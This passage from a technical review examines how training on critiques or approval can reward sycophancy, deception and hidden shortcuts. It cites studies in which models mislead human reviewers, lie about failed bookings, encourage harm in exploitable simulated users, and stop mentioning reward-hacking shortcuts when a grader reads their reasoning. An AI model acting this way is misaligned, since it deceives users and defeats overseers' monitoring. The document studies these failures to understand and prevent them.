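| Low | 21.2 | 36.3 | 38.4 | 61.5 | 46.6 |
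| Medium-low | 32.4 | 43.5 | 46.5 | 61.5 | 50.4 |
| Medium | 39.9 | 49.7 | 46.8 | 61.3 | 52.2 |
| Medium-high | 41.2 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 59.9 | 53.1 |
| High | 43.9 | 46.6 | 42.8 | 59.4 | 51.7 |

On school mathematics, each higher label produced a better score, so the judge's opinion was a useful guide to success there. On HumanEval, the "high" label produced a worse score than every label except "low". On MBPP, "low" produced a better score than "high".

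The code-only model's failures suggest why. It scored 36.0 on HumanEval when asked for "high", slightly less than with no label, and its best score was 44.8, when asked for "medium-low". On MBPP, its programs averaged 1,474 characters under "high" and 915 under "medium-low". Import errors caused 11.7% of the programs to fail under "high" and 4.1% under "medium-low", which Cui and colleagues attribute to a tendency to use external libraries that the test environment lacked. They suspect that their rubric "likely conflates conventionality with quality", so that code with a lot of boilerplate received high marks.

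Another possible explanation is that the model had few examples to learn from, since only about 3.5% of the code documents had the top rating. But import errors had already risen to 8.3% under "medium-high", which was not a rare label, so the judge's tastes seem to account for at least part of the decline. Some of the programs with import errors might have run on a computer with the right libraries, so the figures may overstate how much worse the code was.

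On MBPP, by contrast, every label improved the score by at least 7 points, including "low". This is probably because only mathematics and code documents carried labels, so any label indicated what sort of document to expect. When the researchers labelled the whole mixture, the HumanEval score was 39.5 instead of 50.5, although GSM8K rose to 68.5. Cui and colleagues think the labels on ordinary web pages were too noisy to help, but labels may also have stopped working as a signal for code once every document had one. Some of the method's gains on code may therefore come from identifying a document's source rather than judging its quality.

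Labels also changed how the model named its functions. In the usual version of MBPP, the prompt includes a test that calls the function by name, such as `find_Volume`. With the label "high", the model tended to use longer, more professional-looking names like `calculate_triangular_prism_volume`. It used the wrong name in 58.3% of its programs, compared with 3.9% without a label, and its score fell from 49.6 to 21.8. Cui and colleagues call this an artefact of the test, and they changed the test to supply the function's first line, which is the version in the tables above. Yet the original prompt showed the required name, and anyone who ran the program would have got an error. All five labels had this effect, however, so the habit seems to have come from the labelled code in general rather than from the "high" label in particular.

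### How the test-time critiques were chosen

Cui and colleagues produce test-time critiques by having a language model look at some training critiques and write new ones that describe excellent work. They present this as what a user would do in practice. Their appendix adds that Anthropic's Claude wrote 50 critiques, 27 for mathematics and 23 for code, and that the researchers tried all of them on the benchmarks to search for the best. The critiques ranged from "A masterclass in technical documentation" to "Poor quality content".

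Choosing the critique by its benchmark score brings the right answers into the method. Picking one critique out of 50 conveys less than six bits of information, too little to reveal the answers to individual questions, but it can hide a conflict between praise and success. If a glowing critique led to elegant wrong answers, it would score low and the search would reject it. The reported 55.7 is therefore the score of a critique known to work on these tests, and a user who simply describes excellent work has no assurance that the description will work.

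A search over many candidates also benefits more from luck. Suppose all the candidates were equally good, and chance made their average scores vary with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 50 critiques would typically score 2.2 points above its true value, and the best of five labels 1.2 points above. The larger search alone would then account for about one point of the critiques' 2.6-point lead over labels. The comparison with the unannotated model is fairer, because the researchers ran the same search for it.

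A user who skipped the search and always asked for "high" would get an average of 51.7, which is 1.4 points below the best label but 2.1 points above the unannotated model with its best critique. So training with labels helps even if the user doesn't know the benchmark results in advance, although picking the best label requires knowing them. For critiques, the corresponding figure would be the average over all the glowing ones.

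### Critiques as information

All of these methods use the critique as a goal, a description of the output the model should produce. A critique can also be a source of information about what went wrong. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction between feedback-conditional policies and their own work in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*.

Repairing an answer and conditioning a new one call for different critiques. The comment "For 1, 2, 3, 4 this returns 3; average the two middle values" helps a model repair the median function, but it would be useless as a condition for the next task. The word "flawless" could serve as that condition, but it wouldn't help with the repair.

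Song and colleagues have a model attempt a task, read a critique and write a second version. Training then makes the second version more likely as a response to the original request, so that the model needs no critique later. Each second version counts according to

reward of the second version − average reward of the first versions

Subtracting the average score of the first attempts lets the model learn from the revisions even when all of them are right. Suppose one of four first attempts is right, and after the critiques all four revisions are right. Each revision then counts for 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If the method instead subtracted the average score of the revisions, as GRPO would, each would count for 1 − 1 = 0, and the model would learn nothing from them.

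They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a much larger model as the critic. On puzzles about who is lying and who is telling the truth, first-attempt accuracy was 5.8% before training, 37.3% after GRPO and 80.2% with their method. On MATH500 the gain over GRPO was smaller, from 52.6% to 54.8%. Simply rewarding both attempts gave 35.2% on the puzzles, because the model learned to use critiques but not to solve the puzzles without them. Replacing the critique with a sentence stating whether the first answer was correct also gave worse results. The model therefore benefited from the details in the critiques, which Luo and colleagues had told their critic to leave out.

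Song and colleagues also added a second objective, training the model to predict the critique of its own answer. This raised accuracy to 88.0% on the puzzles and 56.7% on MATH500. When Luo and colleagues trained their model only to predict critiques, its average on the maths tests fell from 27.0% to 9.1%, which they attribute to their brief, general reviews. Song and colleagues used critiques that point out mistakes, and they continued ordinary reinforcement learning at the same time, so either difference could explain their better result.

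Hübotter and colleagues, whose model reassesses its own answer word by word, compare the probability of each word with and without the feedback in view:

log [π(word | request, feedback, words so far) / π(word | request, words so far)]

A negative value means the feedback makes the word look like a mistake. In one example, a user asks for a function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes one that includes n. After the feedback "Don't include n", the negative values are mainly at the end of the range. GRPO would have lowered the probability of every word in the answer equally.

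On recent programming contest problems, this method reached 48.8% and GRPO 41.2%. The method still beat GRPO when the researchers averaged the values over the whole answer, so that every word again received equal credit or blame. The content of the feedback therefore helped even when it wasn't used to single out particular words. The method depends on a model that can interpret the feedback, and it did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest model in one comparison.

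These tasks have right answers, but success at imitating people is partly a matter of opinion. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to that problem. The model writes a draft and revises it using a judge's critique, and GRPO compares the drafts and revisions with each other. The average score over ten tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.533 before training, 0.678 with ordinary GRPO and 0.726 with critiques.

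Some of these tasks have fixed answers, which helps to rule out the possibility that the model only learned to please its judge. Critiques raised the score from 0.82 to 0.93 on questions about what characters in a story believe, and from 0.69 to 0.80 on predicting the decisions of characters in novels. Scores fell slightly on some tasks, including a role-playing task scored by a model. In another task, two characters pursue private goals in conversation, and a judge rates seven aspects of their behaviour. Ordinary GRPO made the model worse at keeping secrets as training went on, while the version with critiques kept them better. A critique can include a leaked secret that good marks for everything else could hide in a single score.

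Mistaken critiques harm these methods in different ways. A feedback-conditional policy learns from misplaced praise as if it were deserved. In Song and colleagues' method, bad advice leads to a bad revision, but if the reward comes from an answer key, training makes that revision less likely. Hübotter and colleagues' method has no such check on individual words, so it relies on accurate feedback, such as error messages and test results. Song and colleagues' method also loses its check when a model supplies the reward. On a story-writing test scored by a language model, their method got 8.80 out of 10 and GRPO got 6.83. The higher score may reflect better stories or just the judge's tastes.

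## What critics reward besides success

When a model conditions on praise, the critic affects the result only through p(c⁺ | x, o), the chance that the critic praises output o as an answer to request x. If anything besides task success raises that chance, conditioning selects for it too. Some researchers looked for such influences by comparing answers that people and models prefer with answers they reject. Others trained a model to win approval and then checked its work.

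### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, estimated people's preferences from 15,000 pairs of chatbot answers in which a person had chosen the better one. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. A regression then gave each feature a weight:

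P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φᵢ is 1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight αᵢ measures how much the feature matters to people, and σ converts the sum into a probability. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices left out of its training data, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter model trained on the same data.

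Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the features that best predicted which answer people chose. People were also more likely to choose truthful answers. No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 points, so agreement turned an even choice into 56 to 44 at most. But small advantages can build up over repeated rounds of training. If every round favoured agreement by 56 to 44, the odds of agreement would be multiplied by 1.27 each round and by about 11 over ten rounds.

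Agreeing with the user is also often correct, since users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a language model to assess first whether the user's claim was valid, and then how far each answer agreed with it. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more than the rejected one, minus the share in which it agreed less, in percentage points.

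| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people's preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. Their conclusion fits HH-RLHF, the source of Sharma and colleagues' data, but not Chatbot Arena, where people preferred agreement more strongly on invalid moral claims than on valid factual ones. Chatbot Arena is also the dataset in which people judged answers to their own questions, so the strength of the preference may depend on who is judging.

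People can also reward agreement with a false claim because they can't tell the claim is false. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote two kinds of answer to users who held them. One kind corrected the user and explained why, while the other agreed as persuasively as possible. Crowdworkers who could not look anything up usually chose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. Flattery can't explain their mistakes, because the answers were addressed to someone else. A policy trained on their choices would still learn to agree with false claims that most people can't check.

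### Mistakes that reviewers miss

Training for approval can make mistakes harder to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score well on an automated imitation of people's judgements. Their models either answered two-choice questions about a long passage and argued for their answers, or wrote Python programs. People judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, could run the programs on their own tests, and were paid more for correct judgements.

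The researchers trained two models on the questions, one with a reward that imitated judgements of similar arguments and the other with a reward that imitated Chatbot Arena votes.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
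| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of the trained models' work more often, although it was barely more likely to be correct. They got worse at judging even though they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so reduced effort does not explain the decline. When the researchers instead trained models on true correctness, accuracy rose and the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

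The programs won approval by passing simple tests rather than by looking good. After training, the incorrect ones were less readable, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. Reviewers who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on a few simple tests of their own, which the programs often passed while failing the official ones. This happened because the training rewarded each program for passing the two simplest official tests. Wen and colleagues chose that reward after noticing in a pilot study that people mostly judged programs with a few simple tests.

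Confusing code fits the definition of a critic's taste because it raised the chance of approval without making the program work. Reviewers presumably disliked reading it, so a list of what they say they like would not have included it. In the median function example, the danger was neat documentation and a confident tone, but a policy can also benefit from anything that makes a reviewer's usual checks less effective.

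### Users as critics

Companies can also collect ratings from users, for example through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used language models to simulate such users. In each round, the policy talked to the simulated users and was then trained on the conversations they had rated especially highly or poorly.

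The simulated feedback was designed to be exploitable. In one setting, the user asked to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Users gave poor ratings when the policy admitted the error, so the policy learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In a setting that resembled therapy, users gave good ratings to replies that supported their harmful impulses, and the policy learned to encourage them. The policy started as a safety-trained model that rarely behaved this way, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

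Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users exploitable. The rest rated harmful encouragement poorly, and each conversation began with a description of the user's character. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the policy learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful impulses while behaving well with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change, and an average over all users would also hide this behaviour.

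Conditioning on praise would allow the same targeting, because the formula applies to each request separately and the request x includes the description of the user. If a certain kind of user praises harmful encouragement, conditioning makes such encouragement more likely for those users, however few there are. In practice, a very small group might supply too few examples to learn from, but in this experiment 2% was enough.

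These experiments show what training can do when users are exploitable, but they don't measure how common such users are. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become sycophantic. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), OpenAI attributed such problems to giving short-term preference signals too much weight in training. This is a company's diagnosis of one incident rather than a controlled comparison, but it fits the simulations.

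Deployed models already respond to information about who is reading. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, with 3,298 messages written to invite agreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points. Every model's rate rose, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. The experiment doesn't show which stage of training caused this, but it does show that when a model agrees can depend on a description of its reader.

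### When selection increases agreement

A critic's taste for agreement does not make every answer more sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues derive when it does. Consider a request from a user with a false belief. Suppose that the reference policy agrees with the belief with probability q and otherwise corrects it. With a KL penalty of weight β, the ideal result of RLHF multiplies each answer's probability by a weight exp(r/β), where r is its reward. Let m₁ be the average weight of the agreeing answers, m₀ that of the correcting answers and m that of all answers. Then

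probability of agreeing after − before = q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀) / m

Agreement becomes more common exactly when the average weight of agreeing answers, m₁, is larger than that of correcting answers, m₀. The change is larger when the policy already gave both kinds of answer often. If m₁ is 0.6 and m₀ is 0.4, a policy that agreed 40% of the time would then agree 50% of the time, while one that agreed 1% of the time would rise only to 1.5%.

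The reward comes from people's choices between two answers, and only pairs with one agreeing and one correcting answer can create a gap between the two kinds of answer. Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that people prefer the agreeing answer in each such pair, then average them. If the reward model fits people's choices exactly and optimisation is weak, agreement increases when this average is positive. People can therefore favour agreement in most pairs without causing an increase. For example, if the probability that people prefer the agreeing answer is 55% in nine pairs and 1% in the tenth, the average log-odds are about −0.28, because the strong preference in the tenth pair outweighs the weak preferences in the other nine.

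To see how often the condition holds, the researchers added a false suggestion from the user to factual questions. They told a model to write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score for roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write N answers to each question, without telling it whether to agree or correct, and kept the highest-scoring one. As N grew, sycophancy increased on questions where agreeing answers had scored higher on average and decreased on the others.

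This may help explain why Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects when they optimised against the preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers made one model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But during its own reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to tailor feedback to the user's feelings about a text.

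Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief:

λ = max(0, β log(m₁ / m₀))

This penalty is just large enough to return the probability of agreeing to its starting value. The resulting policy is the closest, in KL divergence, to the one ordinary RLHF would have produced, among all policies that do not increase agreement. In the example, m₁ / m₀ is 1.5, so the penalty divides the weight of every agreeing answer by 1.5 and brings the agreement rate back from 50% to 40%.

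A feedback-conditional policy has no reward from which to subtract a penalty, but discarding some of its training data can have the same effect. If the critic praises 60% of agreeing answers and 40% of correcting ones, training on only two thirds of the praised agreeing answers restores the original ratio of agreeing to correcting answers. Both methods require identifying false beliefs and detecting agreement with them. Agreement can be implicit, as when an answer mentions only the evidence on the user's side, so any detector will make mistakes that training could exploit. Shapira and colleagues do not test their penalty, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy.

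### Model judges

Most of the methods in earlier sections used a model as the critic, and a model's scores reflect its tastes. Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model for Claude 2 on their set of misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually scored the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. The 95% figure therefore probably reflects a preference for detailed, persuasive writing as well as for agreement. The agreeing answers also had an advantage because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts with the help of a similar preference model.

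Instructions can change which answers a judge prefers. When Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers at the start of the conversation the preference model read, it chose less sycophantic answers. They also had a model deliberately write sycophantic answers and let different judges pick the best of 4,096. On the hardest misconceptions, the ordinary preference model picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. A perfect judge did so about 25% of the time, presumably because there was no truthful answer to choose. So in about half of these cases, the ordinary preference model chose a sycophantic answer even though a truthful one was available.

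Information about an author can also affect a model's critique. Sharma and colleagues asked five AI assistants from 2023 to comment on poems, arguments and math solutions. The assistants were more positive about the same text when the user claimed to have written it or to like it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. If such an assistant served as the critic for a feedback-conditional policy, some of its praise would depend on how the user introduced the work. A policy that writes only the work can't change the introduction, but it could learn which introductions tend to bring praise.

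Both people and models are known to reward length and confidence. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved of flawed answers that were assertive or verbose. They also describe a reward model, trained on votes from a question-and-answer site, that led a policy to write longer and worse answers. Moon and colleagues found that models judging code accepted more broken programs when the code included a comment reading "correct code".

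A judge's written instructions can also give it a taste. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. They asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for each value without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They also wrote instructions favouring the opposite of each value, then trained the small model Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO once under each set of instructions.

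After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the judge was instructed to favour the value, 36.9% when it was instructed to favour the opposite, and 37.9% with a neutral judge. The gap between the first two had grown steadily, from 0.3 points at step 10 to 3.0 at step 1,000, and it was positive for all 20 values. The effect is modest given that the researchers chose values likely to produce it. When they picked 20 values at random, some increased agreement and others reduced it.

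The result matters for conditioning because a praising critique might well include the word "supportive", which would look to a user like a stated preference for kindness. If the judge used the word to mean that an answer shouldn't challenge the user, the policy would learn that meaning too. Deleting "supportive" from the condition might help, but only if the user knew how the judge used it.

Adding another judge does not always solve the problem. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often but not always reduced harmful behaviour, and no version of the filter was clearly the best. In the ticket-booking setting, the filter stopped the policy from lying about successful bookings. The policy instead learned to talk users out of booking, which also avoided admitting that the tool had failed and was harder for the judge to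 detect.

### Grading the written reasoning

A critic can also change what a model reveals about its work. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets developers see when a model plans to earn reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), uses an existing training run to analyze what happens when the grader sees the written reasoning as well as the answer during training.

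During training, language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but the model did not take fewer shortcuts. Features of its solutions that are typical of shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that grading the reasoning caused the decline in mentions.

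If those features track the number of shortcuts, 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The 61% drop in shortcut language therefore exaggerates how much the model concealed, but someone who used that language to count shortcuts would have seen a large improvement when the model was actually taking more of them. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

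A feedback-conditional policy faces a corresponding risk when the critic reads the reasoning and praises only attempts that show no sign of a shortcut. The critic may be meant to reward honest work, but because its verdict depends on what the model writes about its work, it also praises attempts that take a shortcut without mentioning it.

### How much of this applies to conditioning

Nearly all of the training results above come from methods that maximise a reward, so they may be a poor guide to a policy that conditions on praise. The measurements of the critics themselves (people's choices between answers, the preference model's errors on misconceptions and the reward models' scores for agreement) do not depend on the training method. They are direct evidence about p(c⁺ | x, o), although a preference between two answers is not quite the same as a probability of praise.

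Shapira and colleagues' formula for the direction of the effect also applies to ideal conditioning, which is equivalent to maximising the log-probability of praise with a KL penalty of weight 1. The average weights m₁ and m₀ become the critic's rates of praise for agreeing and correcting answers. One round of conditioning therefore increases agreement exactly when the critic praises agreeing answers more often than correcting ones.

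The size of the effect is harder to predict. One round of conditioning can multiply an output's probability by at most 1 / p(c⁺ | x), while a reward maximiser with a weak penalty can increase it much more. Choosing the best of N answers is closer to conditioning, because it makes any answer at most N times as likely. Shapira and colleagues' experiment with that method is therefore better evidence about conditioning than Wen and colleagues' experiment with reinforcement learning. The starting model in Williams and colleagues' experiments almost never encouraged harm, so one round of conditioning on ordinary praise could not have made it do so often.

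A critic that misleads a strongly optimised policy may still help in the first round. If half of the answers to Wen and colleagues' two-choice questions were correct both before and after training, the first row of their table implies that people initially approved of about 55% of the correct answers and 41% of the wrong ones. Conditioning on approval would then have raised accuracy from 50% to 57%. After training, people approved of about 48% of the correct answers and 65% of the wrong ones, so conditioning on approval would have lowered accuracy to about 42%. These estimates are rough because the researchers measured approval of wrong answers only on questions that both models got wrong.

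Bootstrapping removes much of the protection of a single round. In the earlier example with four types of function, accuracy rose once and then fell, and hidden shortcuts can cause the same reversal. Suppose the model takes a shortcut in 20% of attempts and doesn't mention it in 11.2% of those. Every shortcut passes the tests, but only a quarter of honest attempts do. The critic praises attempts that pass without mentioning a shortcut. Conditioning on this praise lowers the share of shortcuts to 10%, because it removes the ones the model mentions. The remaining shortcuts are all silent, so the critic praises all of them. If the model then moves on to new problems, where honest attempts still pass a quarter of the time, shortcuts make up 31% of attempts after the second round and 64% after the third.

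Some direct evidence supports this concern about repeated rounds. Williams and colleagues mainly used a method that trains on good and bad ratings, but they report similar preliminary results with a variant of expert iteration, which repeatedly trains a model on its own best-rated outputs. That is close to bootstrapping under a praise condition. A feedback-conditional policy mainly differs in that it also learns from criticised outputs, but nothing in the formula means this will protect it when the critic praises the wrong work. Among feedback-conditional policies, the nearest case is Luo and colleagues' model, whose answers kept getting shorter because the critic praised brevity.

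Unlike a fixed reward, conditioning lets a user ask for a different verdict, such as "accurate, and corrects a mistake in my question". If the critic wrote comments like that during training about answers that really did correct the user, asking for one may make the policy less sycophantic without retraining. If the critic never noticed users' mistakes, its comments can't teach the policy to correct them.

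### Judging after the outcome is known

A more thorough remedy is to give the critic better information before it judges. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) observe in *RLHS* that people often rate advice before they know its results. Such a rating includes a prediction, which the adviser can influence. A customer who hears that a television has 8K resolution may leave the conversation happy even if the claim is false.

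In Liang and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a simulated customer talks to a sales chatbot and decides whether to buy something. A language model then simulates the result, such as whether the product meets the customer's requirement, and the judge sees that result before rating the conversation. The simulation can leave out what the chatbot said, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated product by praising it. Liang and colleagues argue that the method helps even when the simulation is inaccurate, because the chatbot can't influence the simulation's errors.

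They measured success separately from satisfaction. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase failed the requirement scored −1. For a suitable purchase, the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable product cost $400 would score 0.8.

The researchers trained one chatbot on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after the simulated result, with a language model as the judge for both. Then 200 people used the chatbots in ten shopping scenarios. They rated the service after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the regret rate is based on these choices.

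| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True success (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a critic who judged at the end of the conversation would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. Yet customers of the first did worse on average than if they had bought nothing (a score of 0). Customers of the second hardly changed their ratings when they learned the result. On a sycophancy test unrelated to shopping, where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685. Training on immediate ratings raised this to 0.700, and training on later ratings lowered it to 0.667.

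Hindsight removes only the errors that the revealed result exposes. In the study with people, only customers who bought the product learned whether it met their requirement. A chatbot could therefore talk customers out of a good purchase without losing their approval, much as the booking assistant learned to steer users away from booking. When the researchers' simulations revealed all the relevant information, satisfaction and true success rose together.

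Liang and colleagues trained their chatbots with reward optimisation and related methods, but they changed the verdicts, which a feedback-conditional policy could also use as conditions. For the median function, the reviewer would comment after a colleague had run the code on real data for a week. Calling the code "flawless" would then depend less on the tone of the documentation and more on whether the function returned 2.5 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4. The reviewer would still miss a fault that never came up during that week.

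## Whether a model learns a general picture of its critic

A model trained on a reviewer's verdicts may learn the reviewer's tastes as separate habits, such as always adding documentation. It may instead form a general picture of the reviewer as someone who reads code without running it and is impressed by signs of professionalism, and write code that would appeal to such a reviewer. On requests like those in training, the model writes the same code either way.

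A model with a general picture of its reviewer behaves differently from one that has only learned habits when the reviewer's tastes change. Suppose both models read in a company memo that the reviewer now dislikes documentation. The model with only habits will keep documenting its code, while the one with the picture will stop, although no training example rewarded it for stopping. Only the model with the picture can predict tastes that training never rewarded, which makes the problem harder to fix. If a developer penalises needless documentation, that model may lose the habit but can still work out what else would impress the same reviewer.

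### Telling the truth or predicting what people will believe

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions. If it correctly forecasts a picture of a diamond because a thief will tamper with the camera, something inside it must represent the tampering. The developers add a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer and hope it stays honest on cases people can't follow.

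This training could produce either of two reporters. The *direct translator* finds where the predictor represents the diamond and reports what it finds. The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe and reports that. If people label every training case correctly, both reporters give the same answers, so they have the same training loss. But when a thief fools the camera in a way no person could detect, the translator reports a theft and the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

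A policy that writes code could likewise aim for functions that work or for functions that the reviewer will believe work.

Christiano and colleagues argue that a preference for simplicity may not favour the translator. The simulator needs a complete model of how people reason, while the translator only needs to locate a few concepts. But the translator's job gets more complex as the predictor does, and the simulator's depends only on how complicated people are. If the predictor represents the world as atoms, a rule for finding a diamond among them could be more complex than a model of a human observer. Limiting the reporter's computing time has a similar weakness, although the translator can save time by reusing conclusions the predictor has already reached. Christiano and colleagues don't rule out a dataset so demanding that answering honestly would be fastest.

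Another idea is to compare a reporter's answers across many cases. Suppose an obscure feature of the system's actions leads to tampering 49% of the time, while the system really stops the thief 1% of the time. The predictor has learned about this feature's effect, but people are unaware of it. When the feature is present, the diamond appears safe about half the time. The simulator has no basis for choosing between the two explanations, so it reports tampering in 25% of cases and a successful defence in 25%. It reports both together in only 0.5% of cases, because either one is enough to explain why the diamond appears safe. Independent events this common would coincide in 6% of cases. People could notice this pattern and penalise it. But a dishonest reporter could learn to correct the pattern, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that this would sometimes take less computation than honesty.

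The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A simulator can also earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories a person would find plausible.

Errors in the labels favour the simulator. If people mislabel 20 of 10,000 training cases, a perfect simulator matches all 10,000 labels and a perfect translator matches only 9,980. Christiano and colleagues think developers can manage this by penalising an answer only when people are confident it is wrong, having another model point out possible mistakes, and rechecking the few labels that most affect the result. They estimate that a reporter that needs 10,000 examples can tolerate only an error rate well below one in 10,000.

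Praise is far less accurate than that. In the earlier example with four types of function, 49% of the functions the reviewer called "flawless" were wrong. Christiano and colleagues also restrict training to questions people can answer with confidence, while a reviewer who praises code usually judges everything, including code too hard to check by reading.

A commenter in the discussion of *Article review discovering latent knowledge burns ye et al* disputes that flawed grading must produce a policy that exploits the flaws. The commenter argues that reward strengthens certain computations inside a network rather than giving it a goal, and that those computations may or may not track the grader's mistakes. This is a good reason not to assume that reinforcement learning must produce the simulator. The argument is weaker for training on critiques, which directly raises the probability of each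 wrong function that the reviewer praised.

Pretraining could make it easier for a model to learn either the critic or the task. A language model is trained on a great deal of human writing, so it already has much of what it needs to simulate a reviewer. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a reporter could reuse such knowledge, but they don't consider this the central difficulty, because a simulator built from scratch might still be simpler than a translator. Pretraining also teaches the model a lot about which code works. For short functions, whose output the model can often predict, using that knowledge may be easier than predicting a particular reviewer's opinion.

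### The coin and the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed in a video game that training can leave an agent's goal undetermined. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which is the only source of points. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. It still avoided the obstacles, so it had kept its skill but was using it for a different goal.

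The reward was correct, since the agent scored only by touching the coin. But going right earned the same points as pursuing the coin in every training level, and the agent learned the goal that seems to have been easier. Langosco and colleagues expect this when a substitute goal is simpler than the real one or offers more frequent feedback. Documentation may be such a substitute for correctness, because it is visible in the text of every function and correctness often isn't.

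Their other experiments show how arbitrary the choice can be. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour more than the shape, though training had rewarded both equally.

A little variety in training can be enough to correct the goal an agent learns. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level taught the agent to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to pursue the coin after exploring levels with moved coins, without any reward there. Mazes required more variety. An agent trained to find cheese in the upper right corner kept relying on the location until the cheese had appeared over quite a large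 area.

The extra CoinRun levels helped because touching the coin still earned the reward wherever the coin was. With a biased reviewer, more variety can make the problem worse, because when the reviewer's praise doesn't match success, training follows the praise. This is like changing CoinRun to reward the agent for reaching the wall.

CoinRun can't show whether a model forms a picture of its critic. Its agent is a small network whose only input is the screen, and it can learn to go right without such a picture.

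### Changing what a model believes about its grader

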